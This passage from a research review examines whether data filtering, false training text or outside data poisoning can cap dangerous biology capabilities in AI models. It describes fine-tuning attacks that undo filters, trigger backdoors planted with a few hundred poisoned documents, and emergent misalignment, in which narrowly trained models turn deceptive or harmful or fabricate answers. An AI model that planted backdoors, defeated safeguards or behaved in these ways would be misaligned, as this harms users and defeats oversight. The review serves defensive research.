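These attacks also required some skill. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, tested how much. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repeat the fine-tuning experiment by Black and colleagues in a weekend for about $760. The improvement on unseen viruses was again not statistically significant, and she had training code that another team had since published. Righetti and colleagues judge the risk from Evo 2 to be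 low. For other models, though, a safeguard can no longer depend on attackers being unable to fine-tune. The online post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* similarly concludes that when capable agents can do the engineering, tamper resistance is largely a matter of cost.

### Why the recovery costs differ

The table compares the computing costs of one successful or partly successful attack from each study that allows an estimate. The first two figures assume six operations per weight per token and the price that Maiwald and colleagues used. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the 10,000-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model costs about $50.

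| Model and safeguard | What the attack restored | Amount of training | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03-billion language model, filtering | Prediction of medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | Under 1 cent |
| The same with gradient ascent | Prediction of medical papers | 2.09 million tokens | About 4 cents |
| 3-billion protein model, filtering | Prediction of viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | $47 to $79 |
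| 6.9-billion language model, filtering | Part of a biology test score | 305 million tokens | About $50 |
| 7-billion DNA model, filtering | Weak prediction of mutation effects | 2,000 steps | About $116 |

These figures span more than four orders of magnitude, and the safeguard that multiplied the attacker's work by 20 is among those that take the least work to undo, so the figures can't be used to rank the safeguards.

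Much of the spread comes from the choice of target. Matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers is easier than matching its score on factual questions. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still well short of that score after 10,000 steps, so the $50 paid for only a partial recovery.

Stronger filters also leave more for fine-tuning to restore, but not in proportion to how much they remove. In Maiwald and colleagues' models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many protein entries as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Results for the same method can also differ between studies. Glarou and Jaggi found token removal about twice as hard to undo as document filtering at a billion weights, while Rathi and Radford's results imply a roughly ninefold difference at 1.8 billion. Both teams removed medicine from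 educational web pages and tried to restore it by training on medical papers, but their model sizes and classifiers differed.

The attacker's data may matter most. Maiwald and colleagues could use public sequences as they were, but O'Brien and colleagues guessed that assembling suitable papers would cost tens of thousands of dollars, far more than any figure in the table. The table also leaves out failed attempts and the attacker's time. The $760 spent over a weekend included the coding agent and is probably closer to the cost of a real project.

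The small amount of compute required supports O'Brien and colleagues' view that good data is the main obstacle for an attacker. To cap an open-weight model, a safeguard has to make the model learn less from the available data, or make the attacker need data that is hard to get. Gradient ascent seems to partly achieve the first. Rodriguez expects false text to do so too, but the false papers that O'Brien and colleagues added produced only a slight delay.

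### Can a large model work out what is missing?

Filtering leaves some of the targeted knowledge in the training data. Radford had seen this in earlier work on GPT-2, which learned a little French from short French phrases in English web pages. Medical knowledge is just as scattered. Only about 23% of Rathi and Radford's documents contained no medical words, according to their classifier. They warn that the benefit of scale could eventually reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter, or from a few found with a search tool.

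A model might also infer missing facts from related ones. Maiwald and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allows. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which still scored 0.091 higher. On a separate set of measurements, unlike any in the fine-tuning data, the filtered model closed only 33% of the gap.

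Evo 2 may also contain relevant information that its ordinary predictions don't reflect. Wei and colleagues trained simple probes on the model's internal activity to predict the effects of viral mutations. Without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, the probes reached a rank correlation of 0.159, about as high as the fine-tuned model's. In the same test, the best probe on Llama 3.1, a language model not trained specifically on DNA, reached about 0.10. Much of the signal may therefore come from simple sequence patterns that many networks would pick up. The difference between the two scores suggests that Evo 2 also learned something from permitted genomes that applies to viruses.

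Other results show the limits of such inference, which works well from closely related subjects but poorly from distant ones. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the damage was mostly confined to those families, so the unfiltered model had needed each family's own data to do well on it. Wei and colleagues' attack transferred easily between species within a genus but poorly between genera. A developer therefore has to remove closely related material along with the hazardous subject itself, and honest users often need that related material.

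The models in all these experiments made immediate predictions, without reasoning in many steps or looking anything up as current commercial models routinely do, so the experiments can't show what a strong reasoner could reconstruct. Rathi and Radford see one advantage for the defence here, because a model that has to work out forbidden medicine from first principles would need to write a good deal about it, which gives a monitoring system more to detect. That helps a company that runs the model itself, but not one that has published the weights.

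In principle, training on false text might do more than filtering to stop a model from inferring the correct information. Filtering leaves a gap that the model can fill by guessing from related facts, but a model that has learned a specific false answer may never make that guess. This advantage would disappear if the model detected that the false answer conflicted with those facts.

### From a few billion weights to a few trillion

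The largest models in these controlled comparisons had 5 billion weights, and Glarou and Jaggi's had about 1 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion, roughly 600 times as many as the largest of these. Companies have tested models closer to that size with and without some filtering, and the effects were weaker. But OpenAI and Moonshot filtered only partially or late, so their results don't show what thorough filtering from the start would do to a model that large.

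In Glarou and Jaggi's four models, the number of tokens needed to undo gradient ascent grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power 0.76. If that trend continued up to 3 trillion weights, an attacker would need about 900 million tokens. At the price used above, the computing would cost around $50,000, assuming that every weight is used to process every token. This is a crude extrapolation from only four models, and the cost could easily be ten times higher or lower. But even if the trend held, which is a fairly favourable assumption, the cost would stop a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

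There is no known comparable study of how well false text caps models of different sizes. O'Brien and colleagues tested false biology papers on models of only one size. Krestnikov varied the size and found that larger models, up to 3 billion weights, were no better than smaller ones at preferring the truth to a consistent false rule. This suggests that size alone doesn't protect a model from a consistent falsehood, at least in simple mathematics. But Krestnikov didn't measure how much true text it would take to correct the models afterwards, which is what matters for a cap.

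Such a study will also need filtered models at every size, because filtering alone widens the gap to unfiltered models as size increases. Testing one small size wouldn't be enough, since gradient ascent multiplied the attacker's work by only three at 113 million weights but by twenty at a billion.

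## Could outsiders cap models by poisoning public data?

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so people outside a company can try to weaken its models through what they publish. Security researchers call this data poisoning. It appeals to people who doubt that companies will limit their own models, because it doesn't need the companies' consent. But an outsider can't remove the true documents, control how often a model trains on the false ones, or test the result before release. Some of the best-known efforts protect artists and private individuals, and others aim to make AI models worse in general, but none target dangerous abilities specifically.

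### Poisoned pictures

Several tools alter pictures in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a network trained on them. "Unlearnable examples", a method by Huang and colleagues, adds a pattern that makes a picture's label very easy to predict, so the network relies on the pattern and learns little about the picture itself. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) instead uses changes designed to fool an existing network. In a face recognition test, a network trained on pictures altered this way recognised the protected people only 8% of the time, half the rate with unlearnable examples.

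Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, targets image generators. An artist can use it to alter a picture of a dog so that a model trained on the picture learns to associate the word "dog" with features of cats. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) found that about 100 altered images could corrupt a model's output for one concept. So few are enough because a training set may contain billions of images but relatively few of any one thing. The damage also spread to related concepts, and enough separate attacks could make a model fail on prompts in general. Of the work on poisoning by outsiders, this comes closest to removing an ability.

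The developers told MediaNama (2024) that they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed work, not to break models. They also cautioned that AI companies would probably find ways around the tool.

### Campaigns against AI crawlers

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, is more ambitious. Its website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and states that the project's members want to damage it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the project asks website owners to feed bad training data to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. According to a member who spoke to The Register, the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs.

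By August, a Reddit group about data poisoning had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing movement that hopes to make chatbots too unreliable to use.

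But successes like the rabies story show little about training. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, without any change to their weights. DuckDuckGo's summary probably went wrong the same way.

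Some planted text gets into training archives. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports on an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. The audit found material from two propaganda networks, Pravda and Glassbridge, and signs that language models had absorbed it.

According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project was inspired by research on how little malicious data an attack needs. That research is sound, but it mostly measured effects other than the one the campaigners want.

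### Small amounts of poison with large effects

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then gave the models the usual further training to make a chatbot helpful and safe. Three of their four attacks used a trigger, an unusual string of characters that was supposed to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to change the model's answers to questions such as which of two printer brands was better or which of two rivers was longer.

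All the effects except compliance with harmful requests were still measurable after the later training. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Without the trigger, these models wrote text as coherent as that of clean ones, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether larger models need more poisoned documents. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples largely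 determined success, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

They did not test whether these triggers would survive realistic later training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### Adding a behaviour and removing an ability

It's tempting to conclude that 250 false papers could ruin a model's knowledge of biology. But a secret trigger has an advantage that false biology lacks, because it never appears in clean text and so no clean document contradicts it. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose F false documents and T true ones bear on a question, and all of them have equal influence. Then

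false share = F/(F + T)

For a secret trigger, T is zero, so the false share is 100% no matter how much other text the model reads. For an ordinary question, T grows with the size of the training set, and keeping the false share at s requires

F = T × s/(1 − s)

Krestnikov's models clearly favored a consistent false rule at 1.5 false answers for every true one. Churina and colleagues' models, which had already learned the true answers, needed at least nine false answers for every true one before they usually gave the false answer. Scattered errors would be even less effective than consistent ones.

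The Nightshade results also fit this account. Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned images needed is about 2% of the number of clean images of the same concept. The percentage is low because each poisoned image is designed to have much more influence than an ordinary one. But the number needed still grows with the data, from 100 for 5,000 clean images to 20,000 for a million, whereas a fixed number worked at every size for the trigger.

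A field also contains thousands of facts, whereas a trigger is a single association. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of poison on at most 100 comparisons between products or facts, which is a million tokens or more per comparison. That is over twice the amount Souly and colleagues used to plant a trigger, and it only biased the models towards the chosen answer. A smaller amount might have been enough, since Zhang and colleagues didn't look for the minimum. They also failed to get the models to answer harmful requests, because the models never learned to write coherent harmful answers from so little data. Even adding a behaviour therefore takes more poison when the behaviour is complicated.

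An outsider might try to avoid these problems by using the subject itself as the trigger, so that the model produces nonsense whenever someone mentions a certain pathogen. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) lists nonsense on chosen topics among an attacker's possible aims. But a pathogen's name appears in many true documents, so the poison would again have to compete with them. A user could also describe the organism without naming it, and strings that only resembled the trigger mostly had no effect on Souly and colleagues' models. Even if the attack worked, it would disrupt the model's answers but leave its knowledge in the weights, much as unlearning tends to do.

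Poisoning is more likely to work on obscure facts, where a few dozen consistent false documents might outweigh the handful of true ones, but an outsider would need to know which of those facts matter.

### How much false text could get in

Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would reach a training set if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with poisoned ones, and ran the pages through the software behind an open training set called Dolma 3. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

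P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. They ruled out online advertisements because the pages that crawlers save never include the ads' text. The comment figure may be too high, since some sites block automated posting in ways that the saved pages don't show, and large companies may filter differently.

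A 0.13% share is small for capping a capability. O'Brien and colleagues' more selective filter flagged 0.9% of web documents as hazardous biology. If Common Crawl has a similar share, an attacker who commented about hazardous biology on every available page would add one false document for every seven true ones. Each false document would be only a comment of about 40 words at the bottom of a page about something else.

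Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change beliefs. Falsehoods therefore survive rewriting more often than nonsense does, which somewhat favours people spreading false biology over people planting triggers.

The team also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how much more often these models preferred the favoured company than clean models did. The table gives the results, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the training tokens were poison.

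| Model size | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, used no poisoned data and removed most of the effect, with more removed in the larger models. This trend is uneven and rests on only three pairs of companies, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation between model size and most of their attacks. But a preference between two similar car makers is also easy to plant, because little in the training data firmly contradicts it, while more true text would contradict false claims about established science.

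### The developer moves last

Even if an outsider managed to publish enough false text, poisoning would still fail in the long run, according to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), because the poisoner has to act first. Once a company has collected a poisoned picture, the person who posted it can't change the poison, but the company can choose its training method or wait years for a better one.

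The researchers tested this on Fawkes and LowKey, tools that alter people's photographs to defeat face recognition. The tools raised an ordinary model's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. But the tools were public, so the researchers could run them on other photographs and train a model to recognise faces despite the changes. That model recognised users of the tools as well as it recognised anyone else. A separate detector caught 99.8% of altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged had been altered.

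A company could also defeat the poison by waiting for a newer model. An updated version of Fawkes completely defeated the model it targeted but failed against newer ones. The update also did little for people who had already posted pictures altered with the old version. When half of a person's pictures carried the old changes and half the new, even the targeted model made errors only 6% of the time. A single unaltered picture online could also undo much of the protection, and most people had posted unaltered pictures before these tools existed. The researchers conclude that there can be no arms race, because better poison can't protect pictures that a company already has.

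Later evidence about Nightshade supports them. The University of Cambridge reports that a tool called LightShed detected Nightshade's images with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection. LightShed's creators hope their work will lead to stronger protective tools, but these would help only with pictures that artists publish from then on. Nightshade's lead author had told The Markup (2023) that it could do nothing for images that companies had already collected.

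Poisoning can be worthwhile for artists even if it doesn't work forever. They want payment or to be left alone, so Nightshade does what Shan and colleagues wanted if detecting and cleaning altered pictures costs more than a licence. That isn't enough for a capability cap, which has to hold against developers and attackers who are willing to pay.

Old clean copies also go out of date. Faces change slowly, so pictures from before the first poisoning tools stay useful for years, but an archive from 2020 contains no art or news from 2026. Poisoning new work therefore has some value for artists and reporters. It is much less useful for limiting hazardous biology capabilities, because a great deal of the important literature is already in archives that no one can now poison.

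The best reply is that false text need not carry a detectable pattern. Fawkes and Nightshade make changes that a detector can learn to recognise, whereas a well-written false sentence looks like any other. Zhang and colleagues expect their belief-changing text to pass most filters for this reason. Developers can still judge text by its source. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. For biology, developers could rely more on journals and textbooks, which outsiders can't easily alter.

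Poison Fountain's buggy code is probably easier to catch than false prose, because a developer can run code and see whether it works. Landymore leaves open whether companies will be able to filter out the buggy code.

The companies with the most capable models can also best afford such checks. Graf and colleagues expect poisoning to be a greater danger to models in languages with little text online, where a small amount of poison makes up a larger share of the data. They expect the same for projects that publish their data sources and filters, because attackers can study them. Outsiders would therefore find it easiest to damage models that are unlikely to have the dangerous abilities.

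## What else does false training data change?

A developer who trains a model on false biology wants it to get biology wrong but otherwise stay the same. Research on fine-tuning gives some reason to doubt that this is possible. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

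### Training a model against what it knows

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that the examples don't have to be harmful. It used four subjects in which a wrong answer does little damage: school arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote wrong answers to a set of questions, then rewrote them three times, making them worse each time. A second model rated how wrong each answer was, and the team sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the level-one answer was Madrid, and the level-five answer was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

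The team then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on one level at a time and asked it questions unrelated to the training subject. The model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on the mildest arithmetic errors and more than 60% of the time after training on the worst, which caused little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The correlation was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

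The fine-tuned models answered open questions incorrectly, but still assigned the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones when given a list of options. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this conflict causes the misalignment. Internal signals associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative scheming also rose more than those for other traits. For the most extreme results, though, a simpler explanation is possible. The model may have learned to imitate a joker or a saboteur, the kind of person who would claim that the Eiffel Tower is in the sea.

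A second experiment used more ordinary falsehoods. The team picked 12 facts that the model already got right and trained it on false versions, one fact at a time. A model wrote the training answers under one of two prompts. In the first, the team told it to answer incorrectly, based on a false claim (for example, that Britain voted to stay in the European Union), and never to admit that the claim was false. In the second, they gave it a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only questions and answers.

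On one set of test questions, the coherent story caused less misalignment for all 12 facts. On the other set, it caused less for 11 facts and the same amount for the twelfth. The difference was tiny for a few facts. Among the models trained on the deliberately incorrect answers, those that kept more of their belief in the truth were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one question set and 0.77 on the other.

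The results of the two experiments are somewhat inconsistent. In the first, a probe became less able to distinguish the trained answers from the truth as those answers became more absurd, even though misalignment was rising. In the second, which used a truth probe to measure belief, the models whose probes favoured the truth most strongly behaved worst. It is therefore unclear which measure of belief a developer should watch.

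Other researchers have found emergent misalignment less common than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saw it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, though larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late in fine-tuning, after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping early often prevented it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data.

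### From fine-tuning to pretraining

If misalignment comes from contradicting what a model already believes, corrupted pretraining data should cause less of it. A model that reads false virology from the start, with the true papers filtered out, has no earlier belief to contradict. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues can't confirm this, because they dropped every fact the original model had no belief about. Those facts all concerned events after its training data ended, and they would have been the closest match to a model learning a subject for the first time.

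The form of the data matters too. Their examples were answers in the assistant's own voice, so the model was trained to give false answers itself. A model can learn to predict a false journal article, which is somebody else's text, without learning anything about how an assistant should behave. The team did not test training on documents, and the only training method they used was LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights.

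The danger is greater if a developer mixes false papers with true ones, because the model may learn both versions. It is probably greatest when a developer fine-tunes a finished model on incompetent answers, as O'Brien and colleagues did with two small models. As in the experiments above, the model has already learned the truth and is then trained to give wrong answers itself.

There is little direct evidence about pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of one kind of data in the pretraining of models that learned an artificial task world. This had little effect on how far misalignment spread from an easy task, but it made misalignment from a hard task spread more widely. Repeating the test in natural language would be prohibitively expensive because it would require training many large models from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found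 that the pretraining mix affects a model's ordinary behaviour but doesn't prevent later fine-tuning on narrow harmful data from making it misaligned, as happened to all four of the models tested.

False virology could have a bad influence on a model even if it made up only a tiny part of the pretraining set. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that diluting harmful data can hide its influence instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

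A model with corrupted virology might similarly pass every general test and misbehave only in conversations about viruses. This is speculative, since the recipes were harmful and came in fine-tuning, but it would be easy to check by adding biological details to the standard test questions.

### False facts in later decisions

A falsehood learned in training can affect even a well-behaved model's work on tasks where nobody is looking for it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false fact. They trained matching models on true statements, then tested both groups with a guessing game.

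In the game, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program can correct for one wrong answer. Its rule never changes, so its pick can change only if the model's answers change.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game picks false capital (true training) | Game picks false capital (false training) | Game accuracy (true training) | Game accuracy (false training) |
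|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

The model gave the false capital in answer to almost every direct question but used it in only a small share of the games. This is a problem for a capability cap, because a model could fail a quiz on dangerous biology and still use much of the true biology in a project. The result may depend on how the researchers planted the falsehoods. They repeated short statements built from templates, whereas Slocum and colleagues used varied documents and found that their false claims usually affected later tasks.

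The opposite failure, in which a model prefers the true capital when asked directly but picks the false one in a game, matters more to ordinary users. With 500 false statements per fact, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Testing only the direct question would have missed the problem with these facts. In the smallest model, they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct pick changed to the false capital. False training also produced wrong picks other than the planted one. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, while its picks of the false capital rose by only 10.

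Tian and Rizoiu then retrained one model on the truth. It came to prefer the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below guessing. A model that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same retraining. The retrained model also failed questions that didn't depend on which capital was right, so it had probably lost the ability to handle this kind of question at all. That makes its low score weaker evidence that an attacker could restore the facts without restoring the ability to use them. When the researchers had added the false statements to the true ones instead of replacing them, most of the accuracy survived retraining.

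A model trained on real misinformation can repeat a false claim without the figure that originally came with it. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people, but had charged 24 over fires they were alleged to have lit deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts and prompted it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on unrelated text. Only seven of those 15 answers contained the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

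The wording had more effect than the number. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to the false story in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct count of 24, while passages with the inflated count but the correct legal description never did. A developer who wants to contain a falsehood therefore has to check the relationships it implies as well as the names and figures.

Training on false capitals lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by 4.4 points. Training on true capitals lowered it by only 0.3 points less, a difference small enough to be chance. Most of the loss therefore came from the narrow extra training, not from the false answers.

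### Ignorance and confident error

For a doctor, a model that confidently lists the wrong side effects for a drug is more dangerous than one that admits it doesn't know them, especially if its other answers have been reliable.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Oermann and colleagues added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used training set. NYU Langone, the medical centre where Oermann works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical output. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* put the increase in harmful content at 4.8%. That increase is far too small to cap a capability, but a hospital would not accept it. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the corrupted models.

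A cap would use much more false text, and its errors could spread from the hazardous field into ordinary medicine. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning on political opinions also influenced related tasks, and that the effect faded as the subject became more distant.

A model trained on filtered data may also invent answers instead of admitting ignorance. Rathi and Radford's filtered model, for example, invented causes of botulism. How often a model admits ignorance depends on more than how much it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of the questions acceptably. But Llama declined to answer more often, and it invented an answer 30% of the time, compared with 59% for Gemma.

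Unlearning has the same problem. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods, and none met their standards for honesty. They expect an honest model to acknowledge that it lacks the forgotten knowledge, and to keep doing so when the user rephrases or repeats the question. After unlearning with RMU, for example, a model made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. The researchers consider replacing a fact with a plausible falsehood worse for the user than admitting uncertainty.

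They also made some progress by training an RMU-treated model further, so that its internal response to forgotten topics resembled its response when refusing. The model then declined questions on those topics, and kept declining after a follow-up, nearly twice as often as with the next best method. A developer could do the same with a filtered model, which really lacks the knowledge, but would have to teach a corrupted model to decline questions it can answer fluently.

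Training the model to refuse questions on the corrupted topics may still be the best way to protect honest users. They would get a refusal, and only someone who bypassed it would get false answers. But no model refuses exactly the questions it should. It might give a false answer to a question about a harmless relative of a dangerous virus, and the person who asked would have no warning.

### The case for misleading people

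Rodriguez wants to reduce the danger from malicious users "without penalizing normal users", and the argument has some force. Few people need a protocol for making a dangerous pathogen. A plotter who gets a refusal knows to try another prompt or another model, but one who gets a convincing wrong protocol could waste months of work and money before discovering the mistake. If one error is enough to ruin the experiment, the model needs to be wrong about only a few details.

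A wrong answer could lead someone trying to build a weapon to expose people nearby to something harmful, even if it prevented the intended weapon. Wrong answers about a dangerous organism would also reach many more students, journalists and health workers than people planning an attack. Nobody has measured the harm to these users or the benefit of misleading attackers, so we can't yet weigh one against the other.

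A company that runs its own model can mislead suspected attackers without corrupting the model for everyone. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a defence that answers these users with harmless text made to look like the result of a successful attack, so they stop refining their prompts. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses vague, overlong replies to convince attackers that they are close to success. Both defences will sometimes misjudge and deceive an honest user, but the company can correct that mistake without retraining the model.

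Identity checks are another option. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* proposes a separate biology service that would require users to submit something like a passport. The service would also cost more, perhaps five times as much, to discourage unnecessary use and pay for the checks. A vaccine researcher could then get accurate answers. For a model kept on a company's own servers, these measures seem better than false training data. But they don't work once someone has downloaded or stolen the weights, so corruption would need to be shown to work in those cases.

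An honest developer would then have to disclose what it had done. Disclosure might weaken the protection less than it seems to, because an attacker who learns that some of a model's virology is false, but not which parts, still has to check everything. Honest users would know to look elsewhere, but only if the warning stays with the model. A company might fine-tune an open-weight model, rename it and sell it to clinics that never see the original notice. Developers couldn't rely on the model to repeat the warning itself, because the models that Slocum and colleagues trained often defended their implanted claims even after being told that they had learned something false.

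### Auditing a model that is wrong on purpose

An auditor normally treats a wrong answer as a fault. In a deliberately corrupted model, a false statement about a virus might be deliberate, an accidental effect of training on another falsehood, or the work of an outsider who poisoned the data. To tell these apart, the auditor would need a list of the intended falsehoods. That list would help an attacker by showing which facts the developer considered dangerous and which answers to distrust.

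Screening the training data doesn't solve the problem. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran their false facts through two content filters, and neither flagged more than about 2% of any set, although both flagged at least three-quarters of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A method that examined the original model's internal activity responded to the falsehoods, but it gave similar readings for the deliberately incorrect answers and the coherent stories, so it couldn't predict which would cause more misalignment.

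Tests of the finished model also have gaps. General benchmarks didn't detect the poisoned medical models, and direct questions didn't reveal facts that changed decisions in the guessing game. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main sign that a medical model is safe, and recommends comparing answers with biomedical databases. Oermann's team built such a checker, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in a simulation. A checker like this could help a hospital protect itself from a corrupted model, but it could also help an attacker find the falsehoods if the database covered the hazardous field.

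A developer's false documents might also leak onto the web. Other companies could then train on them without knowing their purpose, and those companies' models would spread the errors without any disclosure. The developer would have to guard the false documents almost as carefully as the hazardous papers they replaced.

### A tool for censors

A method that makes a model reliably wrong about virology could also make it wrong about a massacre or an election. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who build safeguards for AI are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. They distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from manipulation, which distorts it. Their discussion of pretraining covers filtering, which withholds information. They consider it the most expensive of the methods they examine but also the one with the deepest effect. Their argument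 applies even more strongly to corruption, because it distorts information.

Their main examples come from China. Companies there filter politically sensitive material out of training data, and the Communist Party's newspaper has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Some Western models also give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese state has controlled so much of the available text in that script.

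Ball and Hackemann also consider two opposing views. One is that alignment research should stop because adults should decide for themselves what to read. On this view, jailbreaks are "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship. A successful capability cap would remove this protection, because the cap is designed to survive jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Ball and Hackemann oppose stopping the research because models without safeguards would help criminals and could harm vulnerable users.

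The other view is that the danger is exaggerated, because a government that wants to control what people learn from AI can simply ban foreign models, and courts and laws in democracies limit what officials and companies can do. Ball and Hackemann reply that such laws work only where the rule of law is strong and governments can and will enforce them, even on foreign models. They add that many countries have not yet passed comparable laws. They favour disclosing training methods to the public, or at least to independent auditors, along with competition between models and better tests for suppressed information.

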